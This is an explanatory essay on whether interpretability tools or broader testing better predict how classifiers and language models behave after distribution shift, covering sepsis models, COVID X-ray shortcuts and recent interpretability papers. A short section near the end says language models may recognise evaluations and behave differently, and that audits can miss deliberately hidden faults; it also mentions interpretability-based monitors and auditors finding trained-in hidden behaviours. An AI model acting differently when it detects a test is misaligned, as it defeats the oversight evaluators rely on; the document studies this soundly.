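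Fifty-nine models had an attention head that gave the main clause's verb substantial weight on familiar sentences. About 76% of these models followed the correct rule on new sentences, while the published figures imply that only about 40% of the other 20 did. Ablating the heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so the pattern helped predict which models would follow the rule even though the models did not seem to depend on it.

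Barez and colleagues require mechanistic interpretability to support causal claims, which these patterns would often fail to do. Li and colleagues reply that an interpretation can be valuable because it predicts behaviour, whether or not it describes a cause. They compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Hair colour can help predict how someone will respond to a drug without affecting the response.

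Such predictions are reliable only if the correlation also holds for the next model. An attention pattern that predicts the nesting rule in one group of models may not predict it in another, just as the scanner mark predicted disease at hospital A but not at hospital B. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for models with new training settings, which suggests that this is a real concern.

### Predicting which answers are correct

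In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for causal understanding. They changed questions in ways that should not affect the answers, then tried to predict whether a language model would answer each one correctly.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, requires an algorithm that researchers have already found in the network. One such algorithm completes sentences like "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to". It determines whether the missing name came first or second in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position. Here the missing name came first, so the network outputs "Anna".

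1. Find the part of the network's internal activity that represents the position. The researchers do this by swapping activity between pairs of familiar sentences and looking for the part that changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.
2. Run the network on the new sentence and record this part of its activity.
3. Run the network on a familiar sentence that it completes correctly, such as "When Carla and David went to the shop, Carla gave a drink to". Replace the same part of its activity with the recorded activity.
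4. Check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The correct answer was "David", but if the inserted activity means "first", the network should now answer "Carla".
5. Repeat this with k familiar sentences and calculate

score = number of answers that match the algorithm's prediction / k

A high score suggests that the network processed the new sentence in its usual way, so its answer is probably correct. If unusual wording has disrupted the algorithm, the recorded activity is less likely to have the expected effect in other sentences. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the new question.

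Huang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The five tasks were completing sentences with names, judging whether a price fell within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction to withhold information about Harry Potter. They made two changes to each task, such as adding spelling mistakes or rephrasing the question, and chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy.

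They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its own output, and with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. This one had learned from labelled examples to recognise when the model's answers were correct. Here a higher AUC means that a method is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones:

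| Change to the questions | Model's accuracy before and after | AUC of the best confidence measure | AUC of a probe | AUC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different examples before a factual question | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Distracting text before a multiple-choice question | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

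Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

The price task shows that a good score on familiar data may not hold on unfamiliar data. With the original currency format, the probe had an AUC of 0.955 and counterfactual simulation had 0.907. After the format changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned something about the familiar questions that did not help with the new format.

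Li and colleagues showed that a pattern can be predictive without being causal. Huang and colleagues found that causal features usually predict better than others, but that being causal does not guarantee that a feature predicts well. Some activity in the early layers strongly affected the model's answers but poorly predicted whether they were correct, probably because the model computes it easily whether or not it answers correctly.

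The method works best when researchers know the algorithm in detail. On familiar multiple-choice questions, it had an AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence. These questions ranged from law to algebra, and the only algorithm the researchers could describe for all of them concerned the multiple-choice format. A developer also needs the new question before calculating its score. The developer can therefore use the method to flag a particular answer as unreliable, but not to predict how many such answers there will be.

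### When a model can explain itself

A developer can also ask a language model why it made a decision. If the answer is accurate, tools that examine the model's internal activity may add nothing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that experiments often don't check for this, so a tool can get credit for information that was available without it.

The researchers trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model received ten pieces of information and followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of them. For example, a model might output yes only if the car was red and had low mileage. They trained a third of the models to explain their decisions accurately, a third to give false explanations based on irrelevant information, and a third to give no explanations.

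An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and, in some cases, the output of one tool for the same ten inputs. It wrote down a rule, which a second AI system used to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The average accuracy of these predictions was:

| What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
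|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP, a method related to gradients, estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. Circuit tracing maps the internal steps that lead to an output. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into simpler parts.

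The two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when the model's explanation was absent or false. When the explanation was true, they improved accuracy by a similar or greater amount, but asking the model improved it more. The other tools did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the three groups.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input, and let I be the extra information that the tool provides about Y, once the investigator has the input, the ten decisions and the explanation. If an ideal investigator uses everything available, then

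gain in accuracy from the tool ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is measured in nats. A completely uncertain yes-or-no decision has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If a true explanation already reveals the whole rule, no uncertainty about Y remains, so I is zero and the tool cannot improve accuracy.

The gradient-based methods succeeded because they showed which pieces of information mattered to the decision. In an analysis of the car-buying models, whether the hidden rule used a piece of information explained an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores from tools not based on gradients. Some of those tools' scores mostly reflected which piece of information was being examined, such as the colour or the price, whether or not it affected the decision.

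It is possible to know which information a tree uses without knowing its rule. A tree that uses four pieces of information contains 15 separate tests, and the cut-offs can differ between branches. On these trees, RelP was much better than the ten decisions alone at identifying the relevant information, but every method's predictions were only 57% to 61% accurate.

An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. The best version was only one or two points more accurate than RelP, and the agent found no new source of useful information inside the models.

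When the investigator saw only three decisions, RelP raised accuracy by about 10 points for models with no explanation or a false one, but this advantage shrank as the number of examples increased. The new inputs came from the same population as the examples, so *Pando* tests whether internal tools can help an investigator find a hidden rule, not whether they can predict the effects of distribution shift.

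### Removing a shortcut from inside a network

A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activity as a sum of simpler patterns, called features:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₖwₖ

Here h is a list of numbers describing the activity at one point in the network, and b is a constant. Each w is a feature, and the matching z is its strength for a particular input. Training makes most z values zero for any one input, in the hope that each feature will correspond to a single idea people can recognise. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

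In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to repair a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut. The researchers found the features that most influenced its predictions, judged which ones concerned gender, and disabled them. The classifier became much more accurate on biographies in which gender no longer indicated profession. The repair required no biographies of female professors or male nurses.

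This result clearly supports the argument that understanding a model can help people make it work better when the data shift. The researchers found a feature the classifier should not use, and removing it improved performance on a different population. As with the asthma rule, they also needed outside knowledge, because nothing in the training data showed that the classifier should not use gender.

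The task may not have required sparse autoencoders, however, since deleting gendered words such as "she" from the biographies also works well. This simpler method only works if someone already suspects gender, while a person looking through features might notice a shortcut that nobody had considered.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods more widely. Simple alternatives did about as well at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, tasks where sparse autoencoders had at first seemed promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat the alternatives under difficult conditions.

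At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in users' messages that differed from the training data. The features did worse than linear probes, which apply a single set of weights to the network's internal activity. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Because probes also use internal activity, the result is evidence against this way of dividing the activity into features, but it leaves open whether the activity contains useful information.

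### Why features can fail after a shift

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why a sparse autoencoder's features can represent new inputs poorly. During training, the autoencoder learns features that fit the directions in which the network's internal activity varies most, but new inputs can make the network use other directions.

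In a simple two-dimensional case, all the activity on familiar data lies along one line, and the dictionary represents only that line. If the activity on new data lies along a line at an angle θ to it, the dictionary misses a share sin²θ of that activity, measured by squared length. It misses 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees.

For the general case, the researchers define a faithfulness gap, Δ. It measures the distance between the set of directions that the dictionary mainly represents and the set that the network mainly uses on new data. They prove that

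(γ/2) · Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ (β/2) · Δ²

The extra loss is the avoidable part of the activity that the dictionary's main directions miss. The numbers γ and β depend on how unevenly the network's activity on new data is spread across directions. If γ is greater than zero, any gap causes some extra loss, and doubling the gap makes both limits four times as large.

Lim and colleagues repair the dictionary by rotating it towards the directions used on new data, then adjusting the individual features to fit that data better. The repair needs about 2,000 unlabelled samples of internal activity and took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. To test it, they removed the 32 features that the explanation identified as most important for each prediction and measured how far the network's score for its output fell. A larger fall means that those features mattered more. On prompts designed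 to produce false statements, the repair raised this measure from 0.74 to 0.96. For a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

Rotating the dictionary without the second step closed the gap completely but lowered the measure from 0.74 to 0.44. A dictionary can therefore represent the right directions and still give a poor account of what affects the network's output. The repair leaves each feature's strength unchanged on every input, but it can change the feature's effect and meaning, so a person who named a feature before the repair may need to check the name again.

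The repair requires samples from the new population, so it cannot help forecast behaviour from familiar data alone. It is more useful when the developer has new inputs but no labels for them, because the developer can then update the explanation before measuring the model's accuracy becomes possible.

### Standards for interpretation as evidence

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability can count as a way of evaluating models only if it meets three scientific standards. An interpretation should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it is wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism even when the inputs change. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in situations they have not tested.

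They illustrate these standards with a program that translates the English "the doctor" into the Spanish "el doctor", the masculine form. Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both interpretations fit all the familiar data, so analysing that data repeatedly will not show which is correct.

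The two interpretations lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor. If the neuron represents "doctor", it should be active and push the translation towards the masculine form, but if it represents "male", it should stay inactive. Like `())(` in the bracket experiment, this sentence can distinguish between two explanations that the familiar data could not. Interpreting the network can therefore help the developer choose what to test, but the developer still has to run the test to find out which interpretation is right.

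Lee and colleagues rated four kinds of method and found that none met all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are broad judgements, and some may be too harsh. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make falsifiable predictions, and most were correct. But they tested only small networks on two artificial tasks, which is far from showing that attention patterns are generally predictive.

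Sparse autoencoders received a low rating because their features depend heavily on the training data. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who used chat data to find a feature for refusing requests. When the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for the same model on ordinary web text, the feature did not carry over. Before relying on the feature to predict refusals, a developer would have to check that it worked on the relevant kind of text.

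### The state of the field in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how close they are to understanding large networks. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that people can now understand most neurons in even the largest language models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the claim in *I Can See Everything*, along with an estimate that about 90% of the neuron responses examined in one model had a single main function. Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks some reactions to it went too far. Even a correct description of what a neuron does on available text might not hold on other data.

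Neurons already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors, without training a new classifier. These detectors usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

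Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now gives more attention to safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months.

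Anthropic studies models' internal workings partly because reading their written reasoning may become a less effective way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also want to know what influenced a model when it did something harmful, such as attacking a real computer system.

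Anthropic has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its *natural language autoencoders* use one copy of a model to describe a piece of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description kept the relevant information, although the two copies might learn to use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. The method helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

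Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind while people use its models. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

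## Can broader testing do the work of interpretability?

A developer who doubts an ordinary test score can test more widely instead of looking inside the classifier. In a 2021 article on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that rigorous validation protects patients better than the explanations that current methods produce.

Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to explanations of single decisions. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. They doubt that an explanation can help a doctor decide whether to believe the model about one patient, because the doctor often has only intuition to judge the explanation by. Babic and others, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, had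 a related worry that explanations of black boxes give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. If an explanation singles out a patient's blood glucose and weight, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons. But in the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's real weights were worse at catching its mistakes.

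### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

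The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and ignored scores the model produced after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A second hospital that copied Epic's definition might have found an AUC much closer to Epic's.

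Someone who read the model might have spotted one of its weaknesses without any data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have contributed to its poor results. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly repeating their suspicion. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually read, but it was proprietary.

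Results also varied greatly between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not safely assume that another hospital's result would apply to its own patients.

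In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first:

| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
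|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, so in this case testing favoured the less readable model. But a score of 35 meant something different at each hospital. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The Michigan figures also leave out 30% of patients with sepsis, because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before they had the blood count that the model needs for a reliable early score.

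External validation covers every difference between the old hospital and the new one, including ones nobody has noticed. It doesn't cover later changes at the new hospital, or a misleading pattern that both hospitals share, such as the aggressive treatment of pneumonia patients with asthma.

### Testing in many places

Testing a model at several hospitals shows how much its performance varies. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things a developer might want to learn from such tests. Suppose a model predicts heart disease in patients admitted to Manchester hospitals. Generalisability is whether it works in hospitals throughout the UK, a population that includes Manchester's, while transportability is whether it works in a separate population, such as people who visit a family doctor.

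One method they review leaves out one database at a time. Reps, who developed it, had records from five healthcare databases, trained models on four, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each database had served as the test. Combining models from several databases improved how well they ranked patients by risk in an unfamiliar database, but calibration was still poor, meaning the predicted probabilities did not match how often the outcome occurred. A hospital that only needs to decide whom to examine first might accept this, but one that treats everyone with a risk above 10% could not.

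The number of hospitals limits what such tests can prove, however many patients each one has. The calculation for rare failures applies here too, with hospitals in place of patients. A classifier that fails at 45% of all hospitals still has a 5% chance of working at every one of five hospitals chosen at random. To rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30 hospitals without a failure.

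Studies rarely choose hospitals at random. The hospitals that share data may be larger or better equipped than others, so testing a classifier on their data doesn't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

### Stress tests and the COVID-19 X-rays

In a stress test, developers change only one feature of an input and see how the output changes. This lets them test for a shift before it happens. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined stress tests with external validation and post-hoc explanations in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

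Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so any feature that identified an image's source also predicted its label. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks this way on two datasets. The first had 408 positive images from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. In the second, all the images came from the same region of Spain, but the positive and negative ones still came from separate collections.

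The investigation had five steps:

1. The researchers tested each network on the dataset it had not learned from. The AUC fell from above 0.99 on held-out images to 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and 0.70 for those trained on the other.
2. They checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did not generalise any better. The drop also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.
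3. They made saliency maps. These sometimes marked the lungs, but also the tokens that distinguish left from right, the edges of the image, and arrows that someone had drawn on it.
4. They trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but often changed the tokens and image borders too. The original classifiers reliably changed their answers for the altered images.
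5. They swapped the tokens between a positive and a negative X-ray. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

On the negative X-ray, the new token raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of the 1,000 random patches raised it more. On the positive X-ray, the new token lowered the probability from 99.995% to 98.8%. No random patch changed the log odds as much, although the network would still have diagnosed COVID-19.

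The first step alone showed, without any explanations, that hospitals should not use these networks. The explanations then suggested which features might be responsible. The false alarms reported by Adebayo and colleagues show why these suggestions were not yet proof. The edited images gave much stronger evidence that the network depended on the token. Knowing the cause also helps developers prevent the fault. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study collect both positive and negative images.

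DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts can survive external validation. Networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as familiar ones, so if men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both, a network could score well at both partly by recognising men. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That conclusion is less certain than the drop in performance, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from such shortcuts.

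Changing one feature at a time can miss a shortcut if the network can use another in its place. Suppose a network predicts COVID-19 whenever an image contains either a certain token or an arrow. If an image has both, removing one doesn't change the prediction. Testing combinations of changes could reveal the shortcut, but ten yes-or-no features allow 1,023 combinations, compared with ten single changes. A stress test also doesn't show how often a change will occur in use, so it cannot by itself predict accuracy in a new population.

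### Finding out what to test

Someone has to suspect a feature before changing it in a stress test, and interpretation has repeatedly raised such suspicions. Caruana and colleagues found the chest-pain pattern by reading a model's graphs, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tags on horse photographs by looking at heatmaps. Neither group had been looking for the particular feature it found.

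Researchers can also find out what to test without interpreting the model. Badgeley and colleagues used their knowledge of hospitals to list variables that might influence a hip-fracture network. External validation can reveal a fault even if nobody suspects it, as it did with the COVID-19 networks, but only if the new hospital's data differ in the feature the network wrongly relies on. If both sources had used the same tokens for the same kinds of patients, a network could have relied on the tokens and still passed.

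A saliency map can also suggest the wrong feature or miss a shortcut that is hard to see. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps for a later network highlighted the lungs as well as heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The study treats these only as possible shortcuts. Editing the wires out of the images would show whether the network depends on them.

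The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* describes authors who accept that explanations may help developers find biases, but want regular audits once doctors are using the system. As Cinà and colleagues describe them, Ghassemi and colleagues could accept the use of saliency maps in the COVID-19 investigation, because the maps helped researchers study the networks in general and no doctor had to rely on one to treat a patient.

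### Randomised trials

Some researchers argue that a medical classifier needs no explanation if a randomised controlled trial shows that it works. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign patients or hospitals to receive care with or without the classifier, then compare the results. This tests the classifier under the shift it causes by changing how doctors treat people, which tests on old records cannot do. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, says that evidence of better outcomes or decisions in real use will be the most convincing basis for trust.

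A trial could have exposed the asthma rule, but patients could have died in the process, whereas a doctor could find the same fault by looking at one graph. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma and that 10% of all patients die under usual care. As in the earlier example, 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% die if the hospital sends them home. If the model sends every asthmatic home and changes nothing else, the overall death rate rises from 10% to 12%. A trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this rise. Unless its supervisors stopped it early, about 76 more people would have died in the group triaged by the model.

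Cinà and colleagues recommend using explanations to reject implausible models before a trial begins. They point out that trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can quickly become outdated. They also see no need to choose between explanation and thorough evaluation. The main risk of this screening is that reviewers may reject a good model, for example because it uses a suppressor variable they don't understand.

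Even a successful trial is evidence only about the classifier version, hospitals and period it covered. Hospitals often adopt models without a trial. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how well the second version of Epic's model predicted sepsis, but their study could not show whether using the model saved lives.

### Monitoring a classifier in use

A hospital can also keep checking a classifier's predictions against what happens to patients. Monitoring can detect gradual shifts and shifts that nobody thought to test for, as long as they affect the measured results. It cannot prevent the first mistakes, and it may take time to detect a problem. By the Hoeffding bound, the hospital needs about 740 labelled cases to measure accuracy to within five percentage points.

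The classifier can also influence the labels used to check it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if their organs were failing around the time of a suspected infection, meaning that a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient could count as having sepsis partly because the model had predicted it. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals began using the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

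The opposite can happen when a classifier works well. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the illness, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Ploddi and colleagues mention that a model's measured performance may gradually fall because the model has improved patients' outcomes. Some labels are never available. A lender, for instance, doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

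### Estimating accuracy without labels

If labels are late or expensive, developers can try to estimate accuracy from the new inputs alone. Garg and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022 called average thresholded confidence. It uses the confidence that a classifier assigns to each of its predictions:

1. On labelled cases from the old population, find a threshold such that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, 5% of cases should have a confidence below the threshold.
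2. Run the classifier on unlabelled cases from the new population.
3. Estimate its accuracy there as the share of cases above the threshold.

This method fails in the two-hospital example, where the classifier follows the scanner mark. The classifier is about 99% confident when the mark and the sign of disease agree, and 68% confident when they disagree. At hospital A, they disagree for 14% of patients, and the classifier is wrong for about 5% of all patients there, so the threshold must be set so that 5 in every 14 disagreements count as errors. (Because these cases all have the same confidence, the developer would have to choose them at random.) At hospital B, the mark and the sign disagree for half the patients, so the method predicts an error rate of about 18%, or an accuracy of 82%. The real accuracy is 50%.

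No method could fix this without more information. At a hospital C, the mark might still be right for 95% of patients but the sign for only 50%. A quarter of patients at both B and C have each of the four combinations of sign and mark, so the unlabelled data are the same. Any method that uses only the inputs must therefore give both hospitals the same estimate, even though the classifier is right for 50% of patients at B and 95% at C.

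Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Without assumptions about how the new population differs from the old one, estimating a classifier's accuracy in the new population from unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that population. It is enough to assume covariate shift, meaning that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, and that every kind of new input also appeared in the old population. But unlabelled data alone cannot confirm that the relation has stayed the same.

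### Detecting harmful shifts

A less ambitious goal is to raise an alarm when a shift is likely to cause mistakes. Simple alarms respond to any change in the inputs, including harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm designed to react only to harmful shifts. It works with prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from millions of artificial datasets and can then classify the rows of a new table without further training.

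The alarm takes labelled cases from the old population and a batch of unlabelled new ones. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on the old cases while changing its predictions on the new ones. These goals conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, so the network does worse on the old cases than it would if the new cases were very different. The alarm therefore sounds when the error measure on the old cases is unusually low compared with K practice runs on familiar data.

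For batches from the old population, the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

where α is the false-alarm rate that the developer aims for. With α = 5% and 99 practice runs, the limit is 6%. The developer must fix the retraining settings in advance. The researchers' main results fall outside this guarantee because they chose one setting for each dataset using examples of the shift.

Across 14 datasets, the alarm detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods and was better at ignoring harmless ones. But the theory for detecting harmful shifts covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. An alarm of this kind also cannot distinguish hospital B from hospital C, although the shift badly hurts the classifier's performance at only one of them.

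Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) observe in *TrustMix* that a sign of distribution shift does not determine what the model should predict instead. Their method gradually replaces the model's prediction with a fallback as inputs become less familiar. The user can choose the fallback using knowledge of the subject. The method makes this choice explicit but cannot guarantee that the fallback is right.

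### Systems that recognise a test

All these kinds of testing rely on the system behaving the same way in the test as in use. This is usually a safe assumption for an X-ray classifier, which produces the same output for the same image wherever it runs. It is less safe for language models, which may detect that they are being evaluated. A model that detects signs of a test may still behave normally, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it will do in use.

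The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as a combination of audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Monitoring can catch some behaviour that a model did not show in an audit. Both testing and inspection can miss faults that someone has deliberately hidden.

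## Is a good track record enough reason to trust a model nobody understands?

A hospital that has used a black-box classifier for years knows how often it was right, even if nobody can say why. Philosophers disagree about whether this record is enough reason to keep trusting it.

### The surgeon and the robot

Cynthia Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin discuss a thought experiment about a patient who needs an operation. A human surgeon can explain everything about the operation, but 15% of the surgeon's patients die. Only 2% of a robot's patients die, but nobody can find out how the robot makes its decisions.

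If both figures hold for this patient, the patient should choose the robot, because no explanation is worth 13 more deaths in every 100 operations. Rudin and Radin object that the choice is artificial. It assumes that a robot must be opaque to be accurate, and it leaves out which patients the two figures came from.

Differences between the patients could account for the whole gap. Suppose the surgeon and the robot are equally good, but the hospital sends most of the difficult cases to the surgeon:

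| | Deaths among routine patients | Deaths among complicated patients | Share of patients who are complicated | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1% | 21% | 70% | 15% |
| Robot | 1% | 21% | 5% | 2% |

Researchers could rule this out by assigning patients to the surgeon or the robot at random. Suppose they did, and the death rates were still 15% for the surgeon and 2% for the robot. The robot might then move to a hospital where some patients are of a type missing from the trial. If half of those patients died under the robot, while the surgeon still lost 15% of all patients, the robot would save more lives overall unless the new type made up more than 27% of patients.

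A large lead in a fair test therefore gives some protection against a shift. But the hospital cannot learn from the trial how common the new type of patient is or how badly the robot treats them. A patient of that type should choose the surgeon, even if the robot does better on average.

### LeCun's case for testing

NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a debate in 2017 on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning (NIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that it is not necessary.

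By one viewer's account, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters in the end. He compared models with drugs, which researchers test in stages, and gave the example of aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied with the pneumonia case and argued that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that developers have to test carefully.

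Caruana's claim is too strong as a general rule. A test at a third hospital showed that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector had an inflated score, and nobody had to interpret the detector to find this out. But LeCun's concession covers a great deal, since a careful enough test of the asthma rule would have put asthmatic patients at risk.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London developed the comparison with medicine in 2019. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the general position reliabilism. London's argument has roughly these steps:

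1. Doctors know little about how many diseases and treatments work.
2. Their explanations of why a treatment should work are therefore often wrong, while a well-run trial can establish that it does work.
3. Doctors rightly accept such a treatment because of its results.
4. A machine-learning model is in a similar position. It uses associations in data, and a causal story about its output may be misleading.
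5. Hospitals should therefore judge a model as they judge a treatment, preferably by a randomised trial, and should not reject it for being opaque.

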